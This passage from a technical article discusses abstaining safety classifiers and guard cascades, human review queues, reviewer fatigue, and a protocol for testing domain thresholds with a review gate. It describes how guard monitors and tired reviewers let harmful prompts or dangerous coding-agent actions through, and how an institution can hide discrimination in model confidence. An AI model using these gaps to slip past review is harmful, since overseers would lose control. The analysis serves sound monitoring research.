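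Abstention can also widen differences in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. One of their five datasets contained online comments labelled for toxicity, which they grouped by label and by whether they mentioned Christianity. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell steadily on a dataset of celebrity photographs, while on the toxicity data it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

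Abstaining can lower a classifier's accuracy on a group if the classifier makes many confident mistakes about that group. Suppose each prediction has a margin equal to its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Let the margins in two groups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and let accuracy without abstention be 90% in one group and 40% in the other. If the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, accuracy on the remaining predictions rises to 98% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. It falls in the second group because most predictions there are wrong, which makes the confident ones even more likely to be wrong.

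Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that had the same total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but abstained without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst-off group. Training the model to be about equally accurate in every group largely fixed this, and abstention then helped every group. Such training requires group labels, which are easier to get for medicine, finance and law than for personal characteristics.

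Abstention rates can be similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which predicts how students will answer maths questions, the rates were 19–22% for every recorded gender. They varied more by age, from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older pupils had harder questions.

Abstaining more often for a group may even help its members if the reviewer is better than the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about criminal sentencing, where abstention leaves the judge to decide without the model's advice. It argues that women and people from racialized communities may trigger more abstentions because training data represents them poorly, and that the effect on them depends on how well the judge decides alone.

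An institution could also use abstention to discriminate on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an institution can lower a model's confidence for chosen people while keeping its answers accurate, and that checking the model's calibration on suitable data can reveal this.

### Passing the prompt to a larger guard

Another model can handle many withheld prompts faster and more cheaply than a person. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a chain in which a small guard classifies every input and passes the uncertain ones to a larger guard. The study covers 18 guards from four families on 10 benchmarks. Their calibration errors initially ranged from 6% to 28%, and recalibration reduced them to below 2.5% in most cases.

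A chain of a 2-billion-parameter guard and an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cut the cost of running the models by 55%. If the small guard costs a quarter as much per input as the larger one, this saving means it passed about a fifth of inputs on to the larger guard.

In the legal example, one percentage point of accuracy is 100 prompts, which is as many as there are harmful prompts. Before relying on the chain, an operator should therefore check how it changes recall.

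A detector can pass a prompt on for reasons other than low confidence. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues propose a router that picks out the prompts on which a small guard is likely to fail and a larger one to succeed. This avoids running the larger guard when its answer would be no better than the small one's.

### Reviewers get tired and disagree

One reviewer would need nearly 14 hours to check the 822 withheld legal prompts at a minute each. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) includes the review queue in its model. Sending more posts to review delays decisions on the posts already waiting, so the best choice in the model depends on how busy the reviewers are, which a gate with a fixed cutoff does not account for.

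Tired reviewers may also approve things they should stop. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied this with simulated reviewers and 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. The task was not content safety. Each reviewer's reliability is 100% for the first C cases, then falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%.

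| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. Real reviewers may tire more slowly, and they make mistakes even when fresh.

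Under the same assumption, suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 50 read all 822 prompts in the legal example. If the 30 harmful prompts were spread evenly among them, the reviewer would catch about eight, and recall would be 68% instead of 90%. Seventeen reviewers with about 48 prompts each would catch all 30.

Turan also had three language-model personas label the actions, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas, but an operator shouldn't assume that review produces the correct label. The operator could measure reviewer disagreement directly by having two people judge the same sample of prompts.

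### Testing domain thresholds and the gate together

A fair test has to separate what the gate contributes from what the domain thresholds and the reviewers contribute. For medicine, finance and law, it could work like this:

1. Collect harmful prompts and similar-looking harmless ones in each domain, and label them under that domain's policy.
2. Leave out one domain. Train the density models and set the thresholds and the gate on the other two, together with general text.
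3. Fix all the settings, then test on new prompts from the familiar domains and from the missing one.
4. Repeat the process with each of the other domains left out.
5. Compare four systems: a single threshold, domain thresholds, a single threshold with the gate, and domain thresholds with the gate.
6. Give every system the same number of human reviews.
7. Report each domain's results separately, with confidence intervals.

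Every system in the comparison should get the same number of reviews, because otherwise the systems without a gate would get no help from people. In the legal example, each of those systems should send 822 prompts to review, starting with those closest to the threshold. A random selection of 822 prompts would contain about eight harmful ones, so the gate, with 30, is much better than chance. But if the 822 prompts closest to the threshold contained 45, reviewers would catch more harmful prompts by reading those instead. Feng and colleagues compared their guards at a fixed false-positive rate, which is a good start, but comparing detectors that can abstain also requires a fixed number of reviews.

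Another way to compare detectors is to fix the reliability and measure how much human review each one needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for AI agents that check patients' records against clinical standards. They chose a rule for human review on one set of cases and tested it unchanged on others. Two agents had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

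Results for the missing domain should separate harmless prompts from harmful ones. If law is the missing domain and the gate withholds 80% of legal prompts, it has detected that they are unfamiliar, which may be what the operator wanted. The results should still show how many harmful prompts were in the 20% that passed, and how many users with harmless prompts had to wait.

The missing domain also has no threshold of its own, so the operator must decide beforehand which one to apply there, and the single threshold is the obvious choice. Domain thresholds can then help only in the familiar domains, while the gate should help mainly in the missing one. In a second round, the operator could label a few hundred of the withheld prompts, set a threshold for the new domain and repeat the test. This would show whether abstention leads to better verdicts later or only adds to the reviewers' work.

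Small test sets make the comparison harder. With 100 harmful prompts, the confidence intervals for recalls of 60% and 70% overlap. But because all four systems judge the same prompts, it is more informative to compare two systems only on the prompts where they differ. If one system catches 12 harmful prompts that the other misses, and misses only two that the other catches, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

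After launch, reviewers label only the prompts that the system withheld or flagged, which *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* describes as selective sampling. In the legal example, these labels don't reveal the ten harmful prompts among the 8,936 that the detector allowed. A random sample of 300 allowed prompts would usually contain none of the ten.
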